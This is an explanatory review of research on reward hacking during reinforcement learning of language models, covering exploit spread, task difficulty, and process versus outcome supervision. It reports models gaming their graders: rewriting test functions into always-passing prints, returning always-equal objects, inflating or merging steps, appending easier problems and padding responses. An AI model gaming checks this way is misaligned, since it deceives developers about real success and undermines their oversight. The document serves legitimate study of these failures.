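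Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs had no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that type were at least 5 percentage points above their starting share in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In each, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest judge false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In five, it was highest on neither measure.

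Exposure also predicted when a pattern took over. The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before they took over. If a takeover requires a few hundred rewarded responses, a pattern that collects them twice as fast should need about half as many updates, and Lyu and colleagues found roughly this. Every run used 256 responses per update, so they didn't test whether a larger batch also speeds up a takeover.

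In a separate check, they trained the model without planted patterns, against a judge that an earlier study had found to be exploitable. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses contained any of the patterns, and no exploitation followed. In earlier sampling, the untrained model had produced them in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. At that rate, the discovery formula gives a more than 99.9% chance of at least one appearing during the run. But five responses over 300 updates is an exposure of only about 0.02 per update, and in the main runs no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was ever exploited. The policy sampled the loophole, but far too rarely for training to build on it.

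Rare exploits may not always be harmless. Lyu and colleagues trained one small model for only 300 updates, and a longer run, a higher learning rate or a larger reward might make a model use an exploit regularly after finding it only a few times. In the main runs, the planted patterns were artificially common, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. To address this, Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with just two patterns, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs.

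They also tested what happens when developers close a loophole, by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. Exposure predicted which pattern won in three of them. In two of the runs, the blocked pattern was the original winner, and another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure predicted the wrong successor in one of these two runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the pattern got almost no advantage.

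A second score accounts for this by subtracting the judge's average acceptance rate, q₀:

$$\text{propensity} \times \frac{\text{false-positive rate} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

This measure is a pattern's average advantage, weighted by how often the policy produces that pattern. It identified the same winning patterns as exposure in the main runs, and it better predicted which patterns would be exploited at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

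The average acceptance rate also explains why the first exploit to dominate may later be replaced. Once one exploit makes up most of each group, its own acceptance rate largely sets the average. Another exploit can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In four of the runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that the judge accepted less often dominated first. In three of these, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. An audit before training therefore identifies the first exploit better than the final one.

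### The lag between discovery and takeover

An exploit can grow for a long time before it becomes common enough to notice. A simple model, known in evolutionary biology as replicator dynamics, shows why. If d is the difference between the average advantage of attempts with the exploit and attempts without it, then the change in p at each update is proportional to:

$$p(1-p)\,d$$

When p is tiny, it changes little with each update because few attempts contain the exploit. With a constant d, the odds of the exploit grow by the same factor at every update. If that factor is 1.05, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes about 81 updates to reach 5%, then only about 60 more to reach 50%. A developer who first notices hacking at 5% has therefore missed more than half of the updates it takes to reach 50%. Early growth may be faster than this under GRPO, since a lone success gets a larger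 advantage.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of this process before hacking became common. They trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test system with three known loopholes. One loophole allowed the model to return an object whose equality check always returns true.

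At regular points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models scored the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness passed their threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict test results at about step 47, and its exploit reasoning, the ability to explain how to use a gap in the tests, at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, began only at about step 164.

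The full lag between discovery and takeover is longer than the 61 steps between exploit reasoning and sustained hacking. In an example that Beigi and colleagues trace through training, the model was already submitting the object that equals everything at step 40, but believed this was a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick didn't solve the problem and submitted it because it would pass the tests. So the policy can sample an exploit, and training can reward it, well before the model can explain why it works.

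The answers to these questions still gave earlier warning than the hacking rate did. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints (copies of the model saved before sustained hacking began). Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of attempts but often gave high-scoring answers to all three questions, the average hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. Among those that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but rarely gave such answers, it was 25%. Removing the related patterns from the model's internal activity lowered hacking by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the knowledge contributes to the behaviour, but it also made the model fail more problems outright.

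Hacking can return much faster than it first spread. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests, and hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The model's ability to recognize and explain exploits had barely declined during the 80 steps of accurate reward. A low hacking rate can therefore mean either that a policy has never learned an exploit or that it has learned one that the current reward doesn't encourage.

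### From one task to others

The discovery formula treats each loophole separately, but an exploit that a model learns on one task can affect its behaviour on others. SimHack includes these effects, and Deng and colleagues used them to rank prompts by how much reinforcing a hack on each one increased hacking elsewhere. They inferred the effects from their fitted simulator and didn't measure each one directly. The top-ranked prompt was a grid-colouring problem for which the model had memorized three answers and returned 0 for everything else. In the runs where the model could pass by satisfying only the visible examples, such clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass, but it eventually became dominant. A plausible reason is that hard-coding works on almost any problem with visible examples, while a flawed algorithm that happens to pass usually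 fits only one.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during training. In it, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and the measurements are meant to provide a shared basis for comparing and testing those arguments. Knowing which pressures make an undesirable trait spread would also help developers address the cause.

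The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one such trait, reward-seeking, which means working towards whatever the grader rewards. In each environment, a model can either reason about what the grader will reward or just work on the task, and both approaches can eventually achieve a perfect score. The model gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and what it learns in one environment can carry over to others.

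Such transfer matters more when training is more varied. Suppose 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over a number of environments. A skill that helps in only one environment gets 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 100. A habit of looking for the grader's code and satisfying its checks could benefit from all 1,000 updates in either case, if it transfers perfectly. More variety therefore slows the learning of specific skills but not of the general habit. It also gives the habit more places to first appear, so even a habit that is very rare in each environment is more likely to emerge.

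The argument depends on how well the habit transfers. If every environment has a different kind of loophole, learning to exploit one may not help much in the next. Good habits can spread in the same way. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which probably generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favours a general exploit over general competence only where the exploit is easier to learn or earns more reward.

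## Do policies cheat more when honest success is rare?

An agent can go without reward for two reasons. Suppose none of the coding agent's 16 attempts at a bug passes all ten tests, so every attempt scores 0. If most attempts passed nine tests, the reward is sparse because the developers chose to reward only a perfect result. If most attempts passed none, the reward is sparse because the task is too hard for the current policy. Awarding a tenth of a point for each test passed would give the agent plenty of reward in the first case but hardly any in the second, where the developers would need easier tasks or a better starting model.

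In both cases, few honest attempts succeed alongside an exploit. Under GRPO, a success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that succeeds. Suppose one of the 16 attempts deletes the checks and 3 others repair the function honestly. Then q is 4/16 and the exploit's advantage is about 1.7. With 8 honest repairs instead of 3, q is 9/16 and the advantage is about 0.9. Training also reinforces the honest repairs, which make up three of the four rewarded attempts in the first group and eight of the nine in the second.

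But the exploit's advantage stays positive as long as at least one attempt in the group fails. By this arithmetic, frequent honest success should slow the exploit's spread but not stop it, unless the policy learns to solve nearly every problem before the exploit becomes common.

### Training on easier problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on three sets of LeetCode problems. They used the same loophole as Deng and colleagues, in which the model can write its own run_tests(). They also used the same points as Deng and colleagues for compiling and for passing the tests.

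Each set had 992 problems. Before training, the model's attempts succeeded 20% of the time on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment for 400 steps with ten random seeds. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. They counted a model as hacking once its successful exploits outnumbered its correct solutions.

All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set (p < 0.001). The delay is better established than the difference in how many runs hacked. With so few runs, that difference has a p-value of about 0.09 under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

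Part of the delay comes from the definition of hacking, which requires exploits to outnumber correct solutions. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, this happens once exploits make up 17% of all attempts, but if they succeed 49% of the time, exploits have to reach 33%. An exploit whose odds grow by 5% per step needs about 18 steps to go from 17% to 33%, so there would have been some delay even if exploits had grown equally fast on both sets.

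The easy set might also just slow learning down. It includes problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts before training, which produce no differences in reward to learn from. To check whether hacking needed more steps, Wong and colleagues continued all the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. On a shared set of test problems, each model hacked about as often at step 800 as at step 400.

This makes slow learning an unlikely explanation for the four runs that stayed honest, but doesn't rule it out. Wong and colleagues' training gradually lowers the learning rate, and if the extra steps used a low rate, a rare exploit would have had little chance to become more common. Wong and colleagues did not extend the runs on the other two sets.

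### Do hard problems invite cheating?

The three sets contained different problems, so another possible explanation is that models try to cheat more often on problems they find difficult. A harder set would then produce more exploits for training to reinforce, as well as giving each exploit a larger advantage.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, without training them. The models had access to a file system that contained a hidden solution and game code with an exploitable bug. Each game had five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, for example, harder levels allowed fewer guesses. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, although each combination of model, game and level had only ten attempts.

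Two other studies also suggest that models cheat more when honest success is rare. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that shortcuts on a logical reasoning task occurred mostly at the medium and hard levels. Khalifa and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate solutions to their number puzzles and noticed that it sometimes changed the test when it couldn't find a correct expression. Some of these models had already gone through reinforcement learning, which may have taught them to cheat when stuck.

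However, difficulty alone doesn't make a model hack. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight ordinary models directly on their puzzles, and only two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 of o4-mini's solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the loophole. Several of these models started hacking within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning, and two reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%. The puzzles were no harder, but the models now had examples of the exploit to build on.

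In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, hacking tended to emerge when the rate of correct solutions levelled off or fell. They interpret this as models turning to the exploit once honest progress stalls. But as hacking increases, it also replaces correct solutions, so the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the other.

### Retreat and return

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, changed how much honest success counted while keeping the problems the same. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems. Both models could rewrite the test function, though the prompt never told them to. On medium and hard problems, training went through three phases:

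1. For roughly the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them. The models' own solutions failed these checks, so the rewriting earned little.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. This version of the exploit soon dominated.

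The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama on 78.9%. The models had tried the general idea of the exploit from the start, but the exploit became common only after they found a version that earned reward.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating in the second phase because honest reward was scarce. They first tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did return to it. This test has the same weakness as Wong and colleagues' comparison, because the problems changed along with the success rate.

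Wu and Tang's second test avoids that weakness. Each step produced 256 attempts, and they capped the number of correct ones that could contribute to the update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. As they lowered the cap, the honest phase got shorter and hacking took over sooner in both models.

Harder problems cannot explain this result, because the problems stayed the same. Slower learning doesn't fit either, because discarding correct attempts sped up hacking even though it gave the model less to learn from at each step. The scarcity of honest success therefore has the most direct support of the three explanations, at least for two small models and one kind of loophole.

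The cap may affect exploits differently than a hard problem does, though. Honest successes limit an exploit by lowering its advantage and by receiving reinforcement themselves. On a hard problem, both effects are weak because honest successes are rare. But if Wu and Tang discarded correct attempts only after calculating the advantages, the cap removed only the second effect and left the exploit's advantage unchanged.

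Rare successes can teach bad habits even when there is no test to rewrite. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on maths problems with a reward for the correct final answer. In one example, the model answered a geometry question with the number 40 and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so it earned full reward. If almost every other attempt at such a problem fails, a lucky guess gets a very large advantage.

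The researchers also trained models on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. A problem counted as hard if the model had failed all eight attempts at it before training. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many reduced accuracy sharply, sometimes to below its starting level. When the researchers trained on whole sets of problems, they got better results by leaving out the hard ones.

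A developer who wants to limit hacking could therefore remove problems that the current policy almost never solves, and return them as the policy improves. The order of the problems also matters, since Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy ones can make hacking start earlier.

### Partial credit on the same problems

Developers can also make reward less scarce by rewarding partial success. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of tests passed. Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up at about the same level.

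The first hack appeared at about the same time under both rewards. This is unsurprising, because the model can write its own run_tests() in a single response and doesn't need partial credit to build the exploit piece by piece.

The delay occurred between the first hack and the takeover. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage with partial credit, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the higher average reward of the other attempts. The spread of those rewards also matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The table shows how a hack's advantage depends on the partial credit for the failures when the hack scores 1 and the other 15 attempts fail, ignoring the points for compiling.

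| Scores of the 15 failed attempts | Average score of the group | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| All 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| Five each at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.8 |

Partial credit therefore weakens the hack only if it scores better failures higher than worse ones. Even then, a program that passes eight of ten tests scores 0.8 while the hack scores 1, so training still favours the hack. Easier problems, by contrast, produce honest attempts that score as high as the hack.

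Partial credit might still help indirectly if it taught the model to solve more problems completely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models and two training algorithms, without planting a loophole. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. By the end, 44.2% of Qwen3-4B's programs passed every test with partial credit, compared with 46.4% under the all-or-nothing reward.

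The model received enough feedback in the main experiment, where 47.2% of attempts in the groups that provided a learning signal scored strictly between 0 and 1. But the share of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct. A brute-force program or one fitted to the tests could pass most of them, while a nearly correct program with one small mistake could fail many. When no attempt at a problem passed every test, the updates from partly successful programs also pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

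Partial credit also caused a new failure in two of Wong and colleagues' runs. The model's responses suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and it stopped solving problems. One of these runs had no loophole to exploit, so scarce honest reward could not have caused the failure there by pushing the model to cheat.

### A case where denser reward did worse

Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) found in *ACE-SQL* that a denser reward can even undo earlier progress. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about databases in two roles. The model chose the relevant columns as a retriever, then used them as a generator to write a query in the database language SQL. The generator earned reward only if its query returned the correct result.

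The experiment tested two rewards for the retriever, both based on a record of the columns used in earlier correct queries. The retriever received the sparse reward only if it chose exactly the set of columns that appeared most often in that record. The dense reward was the proportion of any one recorded set that the retriever found, minus a penalty for columns that appeared in none of the recorded sets.

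| Model | Correct answers on the BIRD database benchmark | Correct answers when another model writes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Sparse retriever reward | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Dense retriever reward | 62.1% | 62.3% |

The last column measures the retriever on its own, because the model that writes the queries stays the same. The dense reward improved the retriever slightly but made the whole system worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

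Chen and colleagues suggest reward hacking as a possible cause, since the dense reward may favour selections that look reasonable but omit columns the query needs. The formula can also reward selecting too many columns. Suppose one correct query used columns A and B, and another used C, D and E. A retriever that lists all five includes every column from a recorded set and none outside the recorded sets, so it earns full reward without deciding which columns the query needs. It would earn nothing under the sparse reward.

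The formula allowed the model to hack, but that doesn't prove it did, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often it happened. They also offer an explanation that doesn't require hacking. The retriever and generator share the same weights, and the dense reward gave the retriever a learning signal far more often. For much of the training, the retriever's updates were about twice as large as the generator's, which could have damaged the model's ability to write queries.

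In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed up to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a model rewarded only for a perfect order will rarely earn anything at first. This sparse reward worked about as well as partial credit for a Llama model but much worse for a Qwen model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that scarce rewards made training unstable. They did not measure hacking either.

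## Is it safer to grade each reasoning step or only the final answer?

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a maths problem. Developers can grade only the answer (outcome supervision) or each step of the reasoning (process supervision). Neither is always safer. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Step scores usually come from a second model, called a process reward model, whose mistakes the model being trained can learn to exploit. The best results in several experiments came from combining step scores with a check on the final result, while long training on step scores alone often went wrong.

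*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem with grading only answers. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then doubled this because "there are 2 days in a day". The answer, 12, was right, so grading only the answer would give the solution full marks.

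*VeriGate* (2026) states that outcome rewards are hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, whereas process reward models learn their standards from data, so their scores can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to hacking. Step grading also covers only what the model writes down, and penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to omit the objectionable parts without changing its behaviour.

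### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answered incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains a mistake. Human annotators checked the reasoning on 200 problems per model.

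The most outcome-based method repeatedly sampled solutions, kept those with the right answer and trained the model on them. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also built two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake.

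At test time, each model attempted every problem 96 times, and a majority vote or one of the reward models selected the answer. The table lists the selection method separately from the training method.

| Training of the policy | Selection among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
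| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

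The models in the first two rows have similar final-answer errors, but the one that learned only from right answers made many more reasoning mistakes. However, the other model learned by imitation, not from step scores. The last two rows compare the two reward models in reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and the differences are negligible.

Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for this. The outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, but its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. They suspect that such a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. Training on final answers can therefore produce a reward model that checks the reasoning, at least in a subject where bad reasoning usually gives wrong answers.

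The trace error rates are imprecise. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if only mistakes reported by both annotators counted, and 31.7% if a report from either one was enough. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more outside maths, where undesirable behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For instance, a system might manipulate its users into reporting more satisfaction. They generally advise using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

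### Selecting answers and training a policy

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process supervision. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-4-based models and MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. Human labellers rated the steps of each solution as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

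A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. A separate model wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring one had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and maths exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model selected a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

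The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison wasn't clean. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better for every amount of data. For outcome supervision, labels from the large model, which reflect whether the reasoning is sound, worked better than labels based on the final answer, which count right answers reached by faulty reasoning as correct.

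Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also argued that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the post announcing the results, describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But the model that wrote the solutions never received these rewards, because the researchers chose not to use reinforcement learning. They showed that a process reward model chooses among finished solutions better than a reward model trained on final answers, but not that a policy trained on its scores would reason well.

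The two uses put very different pressure on a reward model. Suppose the model gives its highest score to a kind of nonsense that the policy writes once in a million attempts. If developers select the best of 500 solutions, the nonsense will turn up on only about 1 problem in 2,000, and selecting it won't change how often the policy writes it, whereas in reinforcement learning each reward for the nonsense would make it more common.

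In an early phase of the labelling, solutions continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many got stuck in neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress", which hints at what might happen when step scores guide the writing of solutions.

### Why adding up step scores rewards planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model from the PRM800K labels and trained three Qwen models on its scores. Their method, PURE, changes how these scores become credit for each step.

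Normally, a step's credit is its return, the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones. PURE instead gives the lowest score in the solution to the step that earned it and every step before it, and gives 0 to any steps after it. The table applies both rules to an invented three-step solution, with no discounting (γ = 1) and no baseline.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
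|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans a correct approach | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 2. Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. Rounds the result correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum gives the plan positive credit even though the solution is wrong. The update makes the plan more likely and the attempt to carry it out less likely. After many of these updates, the policy may plan without solving anything. With the minimum, the plan and the error it led to both lose credit, as they would if training graded only the final answer.

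A real attempt from Cheng and colleagues' training had the same pattern. It began with three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six solution steps that included mistakes. The sum-based rule gave the thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative credit. The minimum-based rule gave every step negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

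To implement the rule, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and leave the rest of the training software unchanged:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

The fraction gives the most weight to the lowest score. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score and every other score becomes 0, so the rescaled scores add up to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the calculation error in the example gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

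The minimum also removes the reward for padding, but it leaves another incentive in place, as a comparison of four invented responses shows.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| The solution with the calculation error | 0.9, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Three plans and no solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| One plan and no solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

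If the step scores are summed, a response consisting of three plans outscores the correct solution, and a fourth plan would raise the score further. If the lowest step score is used instead, extra plans add nothing, but even a single plan outscores the correct solution because every real attempt at the problem risks a lower-scoring step. Using the minimum avoids reinforcing the plans in failed solutions, but a response that makes only safe statements still scores well if the policy produces one.

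In the experiments, summing the scores made training collapse by step 25. By step 80, the average result on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum score remained stable for more than 200 steps, and its best saved model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone. It also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps.

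Then, at about step 270, the process scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, and it gave these harmless openings high scores. All the runs that relied on process scores alone eventually failed this way.

Cheng and colleagues also found a loophole that came from the baseline rather than the process reward model. When they subtracted an average score for every step, a response with more steps lost more than one with fewer steps and the same total. The model learned to put everything into a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to check. They avoided this by computing the baseline per token.

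Adding some known answers worked best. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and kept the process scores for all of them. Training then stayed stable, and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3%, 5 points higher than with training on final answers alone. One benchmark, AMC23, accounted for 4.5 of those points, but the combination also beat training on final answers alone by about 3 to 4 points with the other two models.

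Checking final answers against known answers didn't prevent reward hacking in every run. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores, one model began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Neither the answer checker nor the process reward model penalized the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates of the first such response.

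### Splitting steps and merging them

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models that write out a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. To create the training labels, they had a language model check every solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step, so they needed no human labels or known answers. A policy trained with their best reward model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 43.9% for a policy trained on the true answers.

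This result shows that a learned judge can beat an answer check, but it provides little evidence about finer-grained feedback. The judge examined the steps, but the reward was only its final yes-or-no verdict, and every token in a solution got the same credit.

When Rahman and colleagues added the step judgements to the reward, the policy found ways to exploit them. One version combined the share of correct steps, k out of n, with the verdict y:

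$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy responded with step inflation, breaking simple operations into many trivial steps. Suppose one step in a ten-step solution is wrong. Splitting each of the nine correct steps into three raises the share of correct steps from 90% to 96%, which adds about 0.026 to the reward without fixing the mistake. If all attempts at a problem receive the same verdict, GRPO magnifies this small gain when it divides by the standard deviation. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 by training step 270.

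Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps in the solution. A correct step then earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. This time, the policy merged its entire solution into one step.

In a third version, a correct step kept its credit only if the solution did well, and an incorrect step was penalized only if the solution did badly. It averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone, so step judgements can improve training. But the policy again inflated its step count unless the researchers penalized extra steps. As solutions grew longer, the judge missed more of their mistakes.

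Policies also exploited the reward model that gave only a single overall verdict. Without strict rules on format, they attempted the given problem and then appended a different problem they could already solve. The reward models graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tasks fell almost to zero. The two process reward models failed this way within 50 to 100 training steps, and the single-verdict model failed suddenly at about step 400. Outcome supervision thus offers little protection when the outcome judge is a learned model. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it.

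Padding can also appear when the graded text is a critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to criticize other models' answers, with a process reward for making the same points as human critics. When this reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A measure that also penalized unmatched criticisms worked for longer, but the model eventually began to repeat the same criticisms. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition first.

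### Careful work that never gets finished

Agents can also earn good step scores without completing their task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters learned to edit film trailers. Its four types of task were selecting shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and a final stage called Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions. During training, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn, and a program, a different Gemini model, or both scored the outcome.

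Zhao and colleagues added the two signals together:

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}$$

The first term is the same for the whole attempt. The second compares one turn's score with other attempts' scores at the same turn. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it fell from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30, so later updates used only the outcome.

| Training | Average on the first three task types | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off by a limit |
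|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus process, fixed weight | – | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus process, decaying weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent made over three times as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes, and it often ran out of its allowance before delivering a result. It inspected more images and corrected itself more often, which the judge favoured. A likely explanation is that another careful inspection looked good to the judge on its own, even when the agent should have been finishing. The summing that Cheng and colleagues identified can't be the cause, because each turn's process credit included only that turn's score.

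Decaying the weight kept much of the early benefit. On the first three task types, the lead over outcome-only training was just 0.009. Only ordering shots improved, while the other two types scored slightly lower. The gain on Fine Cut was much larger. Scoring turns separately may have helped more there because the tasks are long and the untrained agent's attempts had a more even mix of good and bad turns than on the other types.

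Fine Cut is also the only task type scored entirely by a language model, so the gain could partly reflect work that appeals to that model. The test included only 26 Fine Cut tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Developers would need a trustworthy outcome score to choose that moment in a new setting. Repeating each evaluation four times reduced the noise in the scores but didn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

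### Exact step checks in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The model had no learned judge to exploit during training.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems | Valid reasoning on 45 problems | Average deviation from the reference length |
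|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
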